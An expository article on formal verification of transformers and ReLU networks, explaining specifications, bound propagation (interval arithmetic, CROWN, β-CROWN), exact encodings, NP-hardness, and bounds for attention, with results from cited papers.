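# Formal verification of transformer models: what can be proved about their behaviour and about explanations of them

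## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property in every case covered by a precise description. Engineers have applied it to compilers and operating-system kernels, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since the 2010s. A test runs the network on one input and checks one output, while a proof covers every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) draws this contrast for uses such as avionics and medical diagnosis.

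Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Researchers try to prove two kinds of statements about transformers. Some are about behaviour, for example that a small change to a sentence never changes the label a model gives it. Others are about explanations of behaviour, for example that a few of the model's internal parts are enough to produce that label. Understanding either kind requires some knowledge of what a transformer computes.

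### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a series of additions to a running vector, which is also the most convenient description for proofs.

The model first looks up a vector of numbers, the embedding, for each token in the input. Each position in the text then carries its own vector through the network, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network):

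$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}, \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. It then applies softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

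$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head averages the values using these weights, and another matrix maps the average to the vector that the model adds to the residual stream. In a model that generates text, the average for position $i$ includes only values from that position and earlier ones.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Before each block, modern models also apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

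After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through the network is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text.

A transformer can also act as a classifier. Its last step then produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Much of the work on verifying transformers concerns small classifiers, because their output is a short list of numbers and it is easy to state what conditions those numbers should satisfy.

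### The verification problem

Write the network as a function $f$, the set of inputs as $\mathcal{X}$ and the condition on the output as $\psi$. The verification problem is to decide whether

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; \psi(f(x))$$

holds, that is, whether the output meets the condition for every input in the set. The set and the condition together make up the specification, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines formally as a pair of predicates, one on inputs and one on outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to settle the question. In practice it often looks for the opposite, a counterexample: an input inside the set whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

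Take a classifier that reads reviews and gives each one a positive and a negative score. It labels "The service was great" as positive. Would it still do so if the last word were slightly different? Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, the first work to verify transformers, turned this question into a specification. They held every word fixed except one or two, and let the embedding of each chosen word move anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of where it started. That distance is the perturbation radius. The output condition is that the correct label keeps the higher score. For the positive review, the quantity of interest is the worst-case margin,

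$$\delta_\varepsilon = \min_{X \in \mathcal{S}_\varepsilon} \big( y_{\text{pos}}(X) - y_{\text{neg}}(X) \big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}_\varepsilon$ is the set of allowed inputs. If $\delta_\varepsilon$ is above zero, no allowed change flips the label.

Computing $\delta_\varepsilon$ exactly is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so no known algorithm can do it in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Shi and colleagues therefore computed a number guaranteed to be at most $\delta_\varepsilon$. If this lower bound is positive, the true margin is too, which completes the proof. The result is a certificate, a number or verdict that holds for every input in the specification.

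A certificate can also be a radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the method finds a proof. For a one-layer classifier of movie-review sentences, Shi and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.418 (in Euclidean distance) at the most sensitive word of each sentence. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and found that the nearest one that flipped the label was 0.560 away on average. Both figures come from only ten test sentences. The true safe radius lies between the two, since a point that corresponds to no word might flip the label at a smaller distance than any real word does.

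The radius needs careful interpretation, because almost all of the region around "great" consists of vectors that stand for no word, and words with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning. *NLP Verification* (2024) warns that verification loses much of its practical value if the region contains many sentences that no longer deserve the original label. In the measure's favour, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that a certified radius rules out any synonym attack whose replacement word falls inside it. But a harmless synonym may also fall outside the radius, and the certificate then does not cover it.

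### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stricter definition of soundness, which also requires every counterexample the verifier returns to be genuine.

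Suppose the true worst-case margin for the review is 0.2, so the label never changes, but a verifier returns a lower limit of −0.1. The limit is correct, since −0.1 is below 0.2, but it doesn't prove that the label never changes, so the verifier is sound but incomplete. A user who took the negative number as evidence of a violation would be acting on a false alarm. Liu and colleagues regard frequent false alarms as the main weakness of the fast approximate methods for transformers. Exact methods avoid false alarms, but their running time often grows exponentially.

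Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound. The hard part is staying sound while computing bounds tight enough to settle real cases, and most research on verifying transformers aims to do this.

### Why nobody can check every input

Text consists of discrete tokens, so for a fixed length the number of possible inputs is finite. Why not simply run the model on all of them? GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) notes. The number of inputs of ten tokens is therefore

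$$50{,}257^{10} \approx 10^{47}.$$

A machine that ran a billion billion inputs per second would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ years to run every possible ten-token input, the length of a short sentence, from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For twenty tokens and the same vocabulary, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) puts the number of possible inputs at about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran into this limit with very small transformers. The models had one layer and one attention head, and were trained to pick out the largest of several whole numbers between 0 and 63. With four numbers there are $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. They found this feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers. For twenty numbers, they estimated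 that it would take about $2^{148}$ arithmetic operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

If the specification lets an embedding vary continuously, as in the review example, the inputs cannot be listed and checked one by one. In either case, a usable proof has to cover a great many inputs at once.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Published guarantees about transformers differ most in what they range over.

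- All inputs near one point: every input within the perturbation radius of a given sentence gets the same label, as in the work of Shi and colleagues.
- Average performance over a whole input distribution: the model's expected score, on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, is at least some number $b$. Gross and colleagues prove statements of this form.
- The output distribution for one prompt: the probability that the model's response passes a fixed check lies between two proved limits. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute such limits for checks such as whether a response leaks a private email address.
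- A statistical claim from samples: with a stated confidence, such as 95%, the rate of acceptable responses lies in a given interval. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, draw prompts at random, count the acceptable responses and compute the interval from the two numbers.

None of these proofs can substitute for another. A proof that a model is right on at least 95% of inputs allows it to be wrong on up to one input in twenty, and does not show which ones. A proof about all the neighbours of one review has no exceptions, but it does not extend to other reviews. Proved limits on the responses to one prompt no longer apply if a user rewords the prompt. They also depend on the check used to judge the responses. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation must use a computable substitute, such as a list of forbidden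 strings or a classifier.

A statistical certificate can cover a huge space of prompts without access to the model's weights, but it leaves uncertainty about rare failures. If a tester draws 300 prompts and sees no failures, the standard 95% interval for the failure rate still extends to about 1.2%. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass this test about three times out of four. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the samples contain no harmful response, the lower limit on the probability of harm is trivially zero, so such samples do not establish that any risk exists.

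Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees available for deployed systems, because methods that read the weights do not scale and the owners of proprietary models keep the weights private. Privacy does not prevent the owners themselves from using such methods. Wadhwa and colleagues, who work with open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, combine proof with statistics. They compute proved limits for each prompt in a random sample, then make a statistical claim about the distribution the prompts came from.

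### Proving a property and proving an explanation

The guarantees so far all concern what the model does, but a proof can also concern an explanation of how the model does it. Suppose the review classifier has twelve attention heads, and a researcher claims that two of them determine the label. Those two heads are a circuit, a subset of a network's components that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour.

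Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, also known as patching. They replace the activations of the other ten heads (the values those heads compute during a forward pass) with something uninformative, such as zeros or averages over many sentences, and check whether the label stays the same. If it does on a thousand reviews, the circuit looks faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, but the test covers only those thousand inputs.

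Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the test by a proof, in experiments on image classifiers. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, with the remaining components $\overline{C}$ fixed at chosen values $\alpha$. They require that

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}: \; \| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta,$$

so that the outputs of circuit and network differ by at most $\delta$ on every input in a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$. This is again a statement about all inputs in a set, which is why existing verifiers can handle it. If the network's winning label also leads by more than $2\delta$ throughout the region, the circuit must give the same label as the network everywhere in it.

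The property that the label does not change and the explanation that certain components suffice for the label need separate proofs, because neither implies the other. A classifier may keep its label across a whole region without anyone knowing why. A circuit may match the classifier everywhere in a region where the classifier is wrong, because the condition compares the circuit only with the network, not with the correct labels. A proof of sufficiency also depends on the replacement values $\alpha$, since a circuit that suffices with the other heads set to their averages may fail with them set to zero. The proof covers only the claim that the components suffice, so if the researcher adds that one of the heads "looks for words of praise", that description is outside the specification unless someone also states it mathematically.

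An explanation can, however, help prove a property. Gross and colleagues worked out how their small models find the largest number in a sequence, and used that understanding to avoid running the models on every possible sequence. They set the unexplained parts of each model to the values that hurt its performance most. This method, which they call pessimal ablation, makes the resulting accuracy figure a proved lower bound instead of an estimate.

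## How verifiers bound a network's outputs

Most verifiers prove a property by computing limits on the network's outputs over the whole set of inputs. Researchers developed the main methods on plain ReLU networks, which alternate multiplication by a matrix with the ReLU function. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how each method works:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

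The specification is that $y$ stays below 1.5. At any $x$, one of the two terms is zero and the other equals $|x|$, so $y = |x|$. This never exceeds 1, so the specification holds with a margin of 0.5. A verifier has to prove this using rules that also work on networks with thousands of neurons, whose formulas nobody can simplify by hand.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest kind of bound propagation works forward from the input and gives each value in the network a lower and upper limit. Here $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and so does $-x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each of the two neurons has an output in $[0, 1]$. Adding the intervals puts $y$ in $[0, 2]$. Since 2 is above 1.5, the proof fails.

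The upper limit of 2 would require $\text{ReLU}(x) = 1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) = 1$, which means $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at the same time. Each interval is correct on its own, but the addition treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. In a deep network, every layer starts from the overly wide intervals of the layer before it and usually widens them further. Interval arithmetic is very fast, but for many networks the intervals it produces are too wide to prove anything of interest.

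### Linear bounds and CROWN

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU is $z$, and the verifier already knows that $l \le z \le u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU does nothing and its output is $z$. If $u \le 0$, its output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear formula describes it exactly. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

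$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both neurons, so

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

The two right-hand sides add up to 1 because the $x$ terms cancel, which proves that $y \le 1$. This bound is below 1.5 and is the exact maximum.

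Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built a method called CROWN on this idea. It starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and replaces each ReLU by one of its lines. For an upper limit on the output, it takes the upper line wherever the weight is positive and the lower line wherever the weight is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer, collects the coefficients, and repeats until only the input is left. The result is a linear function $a \cdot x + c$ that is never below the output. If each coordinate of the input can move by at most $\varepsilon$ from a point $x_0$, the largest value of this function is

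$$a \cdot x_0 + \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i| + c.$$

Drawing the lines requires $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, so CROWN runs the same procedure for each layer in turn. With $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the number of operations grows as $m^2 n^3$. Zhang and colleagues could certify a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method works for any activation function that can be enclosed between two lines, such as tanh or the sigmoid. Attention needs further bounds because it multiplies varying quantities together.

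The choice of $\alpha$ matters whenever a lower line enters the calculation. Suppose the specification also required $y > -0.5$. If the slope is $\alpha_1$ for $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\alpha_2$ for $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, then

$$y \ge \alpha_1 x - \alpha_2 x = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x \ge -|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|.$$

Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower limit of −1, which proves nothing, while equal slopes give the exact limit, 0. Zhang and colleagues set each slope to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise. This keeps the area between the line and the ReLU as small as possible, and it enlarged the certified radius by up to 26% compared with an earlier method that used the same slope for both lines. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes step by step using gradient ascent, much as networks are trained. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the proof is sound wherever the tuning stops.

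### What "unknown" means

CROWN is sound but incomplete, and it returns "unknown" when its limits are too loose to settle a property. Interval arithmetic returned "unknown" for the true property $y < 1.5$. CROWN would also return "unknown" for $y < 0.9$, which is false because $y = 1$ at $x = 1$. Verifiers often search separately for a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

Researchers regard a wrong answer from a verifier as much worse than an "unknown", and the scoring rules of the field's annual contest reflect this. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a verifier earns 10 points for a correct verdict, earns none for "unknown", and loses 150 for an incorrect verdict.

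### Branch and bound

If a verifier's result is "unknown", it can split the problem and try again on the parts. In the example, interval arithmetic is enough once the input range is split at $x = 0$. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, $-x$ is never positive, so $\text{ReLU}(-x) = 0$ and $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the same argument applies with the neurons swapped. The two cases cover every input, and $y$ stays below 1.5 in both, so the property is proved.

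Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes limits for each case, discards the cases it has proved, and splits the others again. Some verifiers split the range of an input, which works well if the network has only a few inputs. Others pick an unstable ReLU and treat $z \ge 0$ and $z < 0$ as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. In the example, both kinds of split give the same cases.

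Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, because it may be active or inactive. Two unstable neurons allow four combinations, although in the example a split on $\text{ReLU}(x)$ also determines the state of $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Three hundred allow $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A verifier rarely needs to check them all, since tight bounds settle many cases after a few splits, and the verifier can then skip everything below those cases in the search tree.

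In this search, plain CROWN doesn't use the condition that defines a case. Take the case $x \ge 0$ and the requirement $y > -0.5$ again. Here $\text{ReLU}(x) = x$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) \ge 0$, so $y \ge x$. If the verifier minimises $x$ over the original interval $[-1, 1]$, it gets a bound of −1, which is too low to prove the requirement and comes from $x = -1$, a point outside the case. In this tiny network the verifier could shrink the interval to $[0, 1]$, but for a neuron deep inside a large network, $z \ge 0$ is a complicated condition on the inputs.

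Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with one extra adjustable number $\beta \ge 0$ for each split. Since $x \ge 0$ throughout the case,

$$y \ge x \ge x - \beta x = (1 - \beta)\,x.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is zero over the whole interval, so the limit rises from −1 to 0. The method tunes $\beta$ and the slopes together by gradient ascent, and again any allowed $\beta$ gives a sound limit. β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete because it reaches the exact answer if it has to split every unstable ReLU.

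The difference in practice can be very large. Wang and colleagues tested a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3. CROWN alone proved that the network gave the right label under every such change for 1.0% of the images. β-CROWN with branch and bound, stopped at a time limit, proved it for 70.5%. So CROWN had returned "unknown" for about 139 images for which the property was true. Attacks showed that no verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, which leaves 6% of the images undecided. The average time per image rose from 0.1 seconds with CROWN to 21 seconds with β-CROWN.

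Older branch-and-bound verifiers computed tighter limits for each case by solving a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. On one set of 100 properties of an image classifier, such a verifier examined about 1,000 cases per property and took 2,368 seconds on average, while β-CROWN examined about 208,000 and took 118 seconds. The older figures come from different hardware, but the comparison is clear enough to show that examining many more cases with less computation on each can be faster overall. Graphics processors make this possible by bounding many cases at once.

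Verifiers can also tighten the limits by adding cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of values. In the example, intervals alone allow both neurons to output 1. The inequality $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) \le 1$ holds for every input in the range and rules out that combination. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned slopes and split conditions with cutting planes. One of its components, BICCOS, derives new cuts from cases that the search has already settled. On the oval22 benchmark, where at most 29 properties could be true, BICCOS raised the number proved from 20 to 25.

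### Exact encodings

A verifier can also describe the network exactly and hand the description to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables may take only whole-number values. For an unstable ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, let $b$ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. The following inequalities then describe the ReLU without any error:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,b, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - b).$$

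If $b = 1$, the constraints force $h = z$, and if $b = 0$, they force $h = 0$. The solver looks for the largest possible $y$ under these constraints.

This encoding is related to the linear bounds. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the last two inequalities become $h \le b$ and $h \le z + 1 - b$. If $b$ can take any value between 0 and 1, adding them gives $2h \le z + 1$, which is CROWN's upper line. So the fast method solves a version of the exact problem in which a neuron can be partly active. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

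The best-known early exact verifier, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), came from research on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula that includes arithmetic. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

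In the example, the algorithm would search for a counterexample with $y \ge 1.5$. It might try $x = 1$ with neuron outputs of 1 and 0.5. But $\text{ReLU}(-1)$ is 0, so it corrects the 0.5 to 0, and $y$ drops to 1. Raising $y$ again breaks another constraint. After a set number of such repairs to the same ReLU, the algorithm splits that ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Neither case allows $y$ above 1, so no counterexample exists. The advantage over a naive solver is that many ReLUs never need a split.

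Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They proved, among other properties, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. But Zhang and colleagues noted that Reluplex could take several hours to find the exact safe radius around a single input of a network this size.

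Marabou, a later SMT-based verifier, continues this line of work and still runs on ordinary processors. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. The collision-avoidance networks have become a standard benchmark, and a recent version of α,β-CROWN proves 139 properties of them in a total of about two and a half minutes.

### Why the worst case is hard

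Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in a large family efficiently. The proof converts 3-SAT, a known member of that family, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or".

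Represent true by 1 and false by 0. The network computes "not $x$" as $1 - x$, and an "or" of three values as

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. Adding up the results for $n$ clauses gives $n$ exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach $n$ could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

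One difficulty is that a network's inputs can take any value, such as 0.4, and not only 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network to exclude values in between, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it excludes nothing, and repaired the proof. Their replacement requires

$$\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) = \tfrac12.$$

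The left-hand side is $|x - \tfrac12|$, the two-neuron example shifted by one half, and it equals $\tfrac12$ only when $x$ is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only a linear program remains, which algorithms can solve efficiently. The hardness result covers the worst case and doesn't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify.

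### Recent gains

Since the worst case is intractable, recent work tries to reduce the number of cases a verifier must check in practice. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of the information from each split. In the two-neuron example, the split $x \ge 0$ shrinks the input range to $[0, 1]$, which makes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ stable as well. Verifiers for deep networks usually don't benefit from this, because they compute the limits on hidden neurons only once, at the start. Repeating the calculation for every case would take too much computation.

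Clip-and-Verify translates each split into an approximate linear condition on the input. It removes inputs that violate this condition, along with inputs for which the current bound already proves the property. It then updates the stored limits on hidden neurons for the smaller input region. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, this update takes 0.3 seconds per case, against 10 seconds for a full recalculation. Relaxed clipping, the variant that needs less computation, keeps the region a simple box, while complete clipping uses the exact shape that the conditions leave and gives tighter limits.

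On a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the saving in time was much smaller. Relaxed clipping needed 92 million cases on the same benchmark and finished in 99 seconds, compared with 84 seconds for complete clipping. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping needed fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long.

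More importantly, clipping lets verifiers prove properties they previously could not. For one quadrotor controller, the verifier without clipping ran out of time after three days, while complete clipping finished the proof in about 22 hours, using 1.1 billion cases. On a set of image-classification properties, of which at most 168 could be true, clipping raised the number proved from 121 to 131. On a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, it raised the share of images verified from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

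The order of the splits matters too. A poor choice near the top of the search tree leaves the verifier to do much the same work in both halves. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out several candidate splits, and further splits below them, before choosing one. In Marabou, they score a candidate by how many other ReLUs become stable. If $a$ become stable in one half and $b$ in the other, the score is

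$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1},$$

which favours balanced splits: five and five scores 2.3, while nine and one scores only 0.8. Because the trials are expensive, the verifier runs them only for the first few splits and then returns to a faster rule.

The best result Davis and colleagues report is on a benchmark of 235 problems, where Marabou solved 47 with lookahead and 30 without it. Most of their other gains are far smaller. On one digit classifier, Marabou solved 369 problems with lookahead and 370 without it. α,β-CROWN, which already looked one split ahead, became 15 to 24% faster on problems that required branch and bound, and solved two more of them across six benchmarks. Lookahead helps mainly on hard problems. It cut the solving time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

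## Bounding attention, softmax and layer normalization

CROWN-style linear bounds work for a transformer's MLP because each ReLU has only one input, but attention and layer normalization combine several varying numbers at once. Within one block, a verifier loses precision each time it multiplies queries by keys, applies softmax, multiplies attention weights by values, or divides by the standard deviation.

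### Queries times keys

The dot product in an attention score is a sum of products $qk$, one for each coordinate of the query and the key. If only the key varied, each product would be linear and the verifier could bound it without error. When the perturbation affects both the query and the key, the graph of each product is a saddle-shaped surface that the verifier has to enclose between planes.

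Suppose $l_q \le q \le u_q$ and $l_k \le k \le u_k$. Neither $q - l_q$ nor $u_k - k$ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either, and multiplying it out gives an upper bound on $qk$. The pair $u_q - q$ and $k - l_k$ gives another:

$$qk \le u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k, \qquad qk \le l_k q + u_q k - u_q l_k.$$

If $q$ and $k$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, the planes that bound their product from above are $1 + q - k$ and $1 - q + k$. At the centre, where $q = k = 0$, the product is 0 and both planes give 1. No plane that bounds the product from above can be lower there, because it must be at least 1 at the corners $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, where the product is 1, and its height at the centre is the average of its heights at those two corners.

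Each query and key vector in a GPT-2 small attention head has 64 coordinates, so the score is a sum of 64 products divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. An excess of 1 on each product overstates the score by $64/8 = 8$. If the ranges shrink to $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$, the excess at the centre is $\tfrac14$ per product and 2 for the whole score. In general, the excess at the centre is the product of the two ranges' half-widths, so halving both widths divides it by four.

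Softmax magnifies these errors because the ratio of two attention weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. If two tokens receive equal attention but the verifier overstates one score by 8, that token appears to receive $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as much attention as the other. Overstating the score by 2 gives a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the verifier also understates the other score by the same amount, the factors become $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, and $e^4 \approx 55$.

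Part of this excess may be genuine. If some allowed input drives all 64 products to 1 together, the score can reach 8. But queries and keys depend on the same input, which often rules such combinations out. For example, if $q = x$ and $k = -x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the product is $-x^2$, which never exceeds 0. The planes become $1 + 2x$ and $1 - 2x$, each of which reaches 3. Their average is the constant 1, which is still too high but much better than either plane alone. The choice of plane therefore matters a great deal, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network.

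### From fixed planes to tuned ones

Shi and colleagues used the same plane for every product, which is $1 + q - k$ in the example. They chose it because no other plane has a smaller average distance from the product over the rectangle of possible values. They then replaced $q$ and $k$ with their linear bounds in terms of the input, so that bound propagation could continue backwards through the layer. They split softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a final multiplication, which again needs planes.

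A year later, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so the verifier can track which values move together from layer to layer. According to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), DeepT was notably faster than the method of Shi and colleagues but didn't give better verification results.

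Huang and colleagues returned to the planes. They pointed out that the average distance is a poor guide, since a proof succeeds or fails on how tight the bound is at the single worst input. They also noticed that any mixture of the two planes is a valid bound with the same average distance. In the example, the mixtures are

$$qk \le (1 - \alpha)(1 + q - k) + \alpha(1 - q + k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

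A verifier can therefore tune $\alpha$ for each product by gradient ascent without losing soundness, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of its bounding lines.

Huang and colleagues tested a curved bound as well, which for the same ranges is

$$qk \le 1 - \tfrac12 (q - k)^2.$$

The curved surface's average distance from the product is $\tfrac23$, compared with 1 for the planes. Curved bounds are awkward to propagate, but any plane tangent to this surface lies above it everywhere, so the verifier can use a tangent plane and tune the point of contact.

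They compared the methods on small classifiers of Yelp reviews and film-review sentences (the SST dataset), moving the embedding of one word at a time. The table gives the average certified radius in Euclidean distance.

| Classifier | Shi and colleagues | Tangent planes | Mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.307 | 0.318 | 0.323 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.142 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.468 |
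| SST, 3 layers | 0.271 | 0.273 | 0.279 |

Mixing the planes raised the average radius by 9% on the three-layer Yelp model and by 3% on the three-layer SST model. On the one-layer SST model, the gain was under 1%, and the tangent planes did worse than the fixed ones. Checking one radius took up to 100 seconds on a three-layer network, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes. Finding the largest certified radius took about 15 checks.

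Liu and colleagues arrived at the same mixtures from another direction with a method called BuFFeT. At each point the lower of the two planes is the better upper bound, and a ReLU can express it exactly. If the planes are $U_1$ and $U_2$, then

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \text{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

This surface has a crease, and propagating a crease for every product would make the number of pieces grow exponentially. But a verifier can replace the ReLU by its lower line $\alpha z$, as in CROWN, which gives $(1 - \alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$, the mixture that Huang and colleagues use. Writing the bound with a ReLU allows techniques developed for ReLU networks to be applied to attention. The faster version of BuFFeT picks one of the two planes for each product by the area rule that CROWN applies to ReLUs. The slower version tunes every $\alpha$.

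Liu and colleagues ran 140 tasks on each of ten models. Eight of the models were classifiers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were copies of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, trained on the two review datasets. With one layer, BuFFeT certified about the same radii as the fixed planes. With six layers, the tuned version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the faster version up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These maximums come from individual tasks, so they aren't comparable with the averages that Huang and colleagues report. Both groups found that tuning helps more in deeper networks, where each layer's error feeds into the next.

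Tuning makes BuFFeT much slower. On the six-layer SST model, the average running time was 11 seconds with fixed planes, 13 seconds with the faster version of BuFFeT and 974 seconds with the tuned version. On TinyBERT with the same data, the times were 4, 5 and 281 seconds. The faster version adds little time, so it is an easy improvement, although it certified a smaller radius than the fixed planes on a few tasks. The tuned version did worse than the fixed planes on only one task.

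Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid planes at this step by describing sets of vectors with polynomials, so the product of $x$ and $-x$ stays exactly $-x^2$. They asked whether a head still attends most to the same token when every coordinate of the input moves by up to 0.001. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, they proved this in 70.2% of cases, compared with 43.5% for CROWN. A search for counterexamples showed that no method could have exceeded 72.7%.

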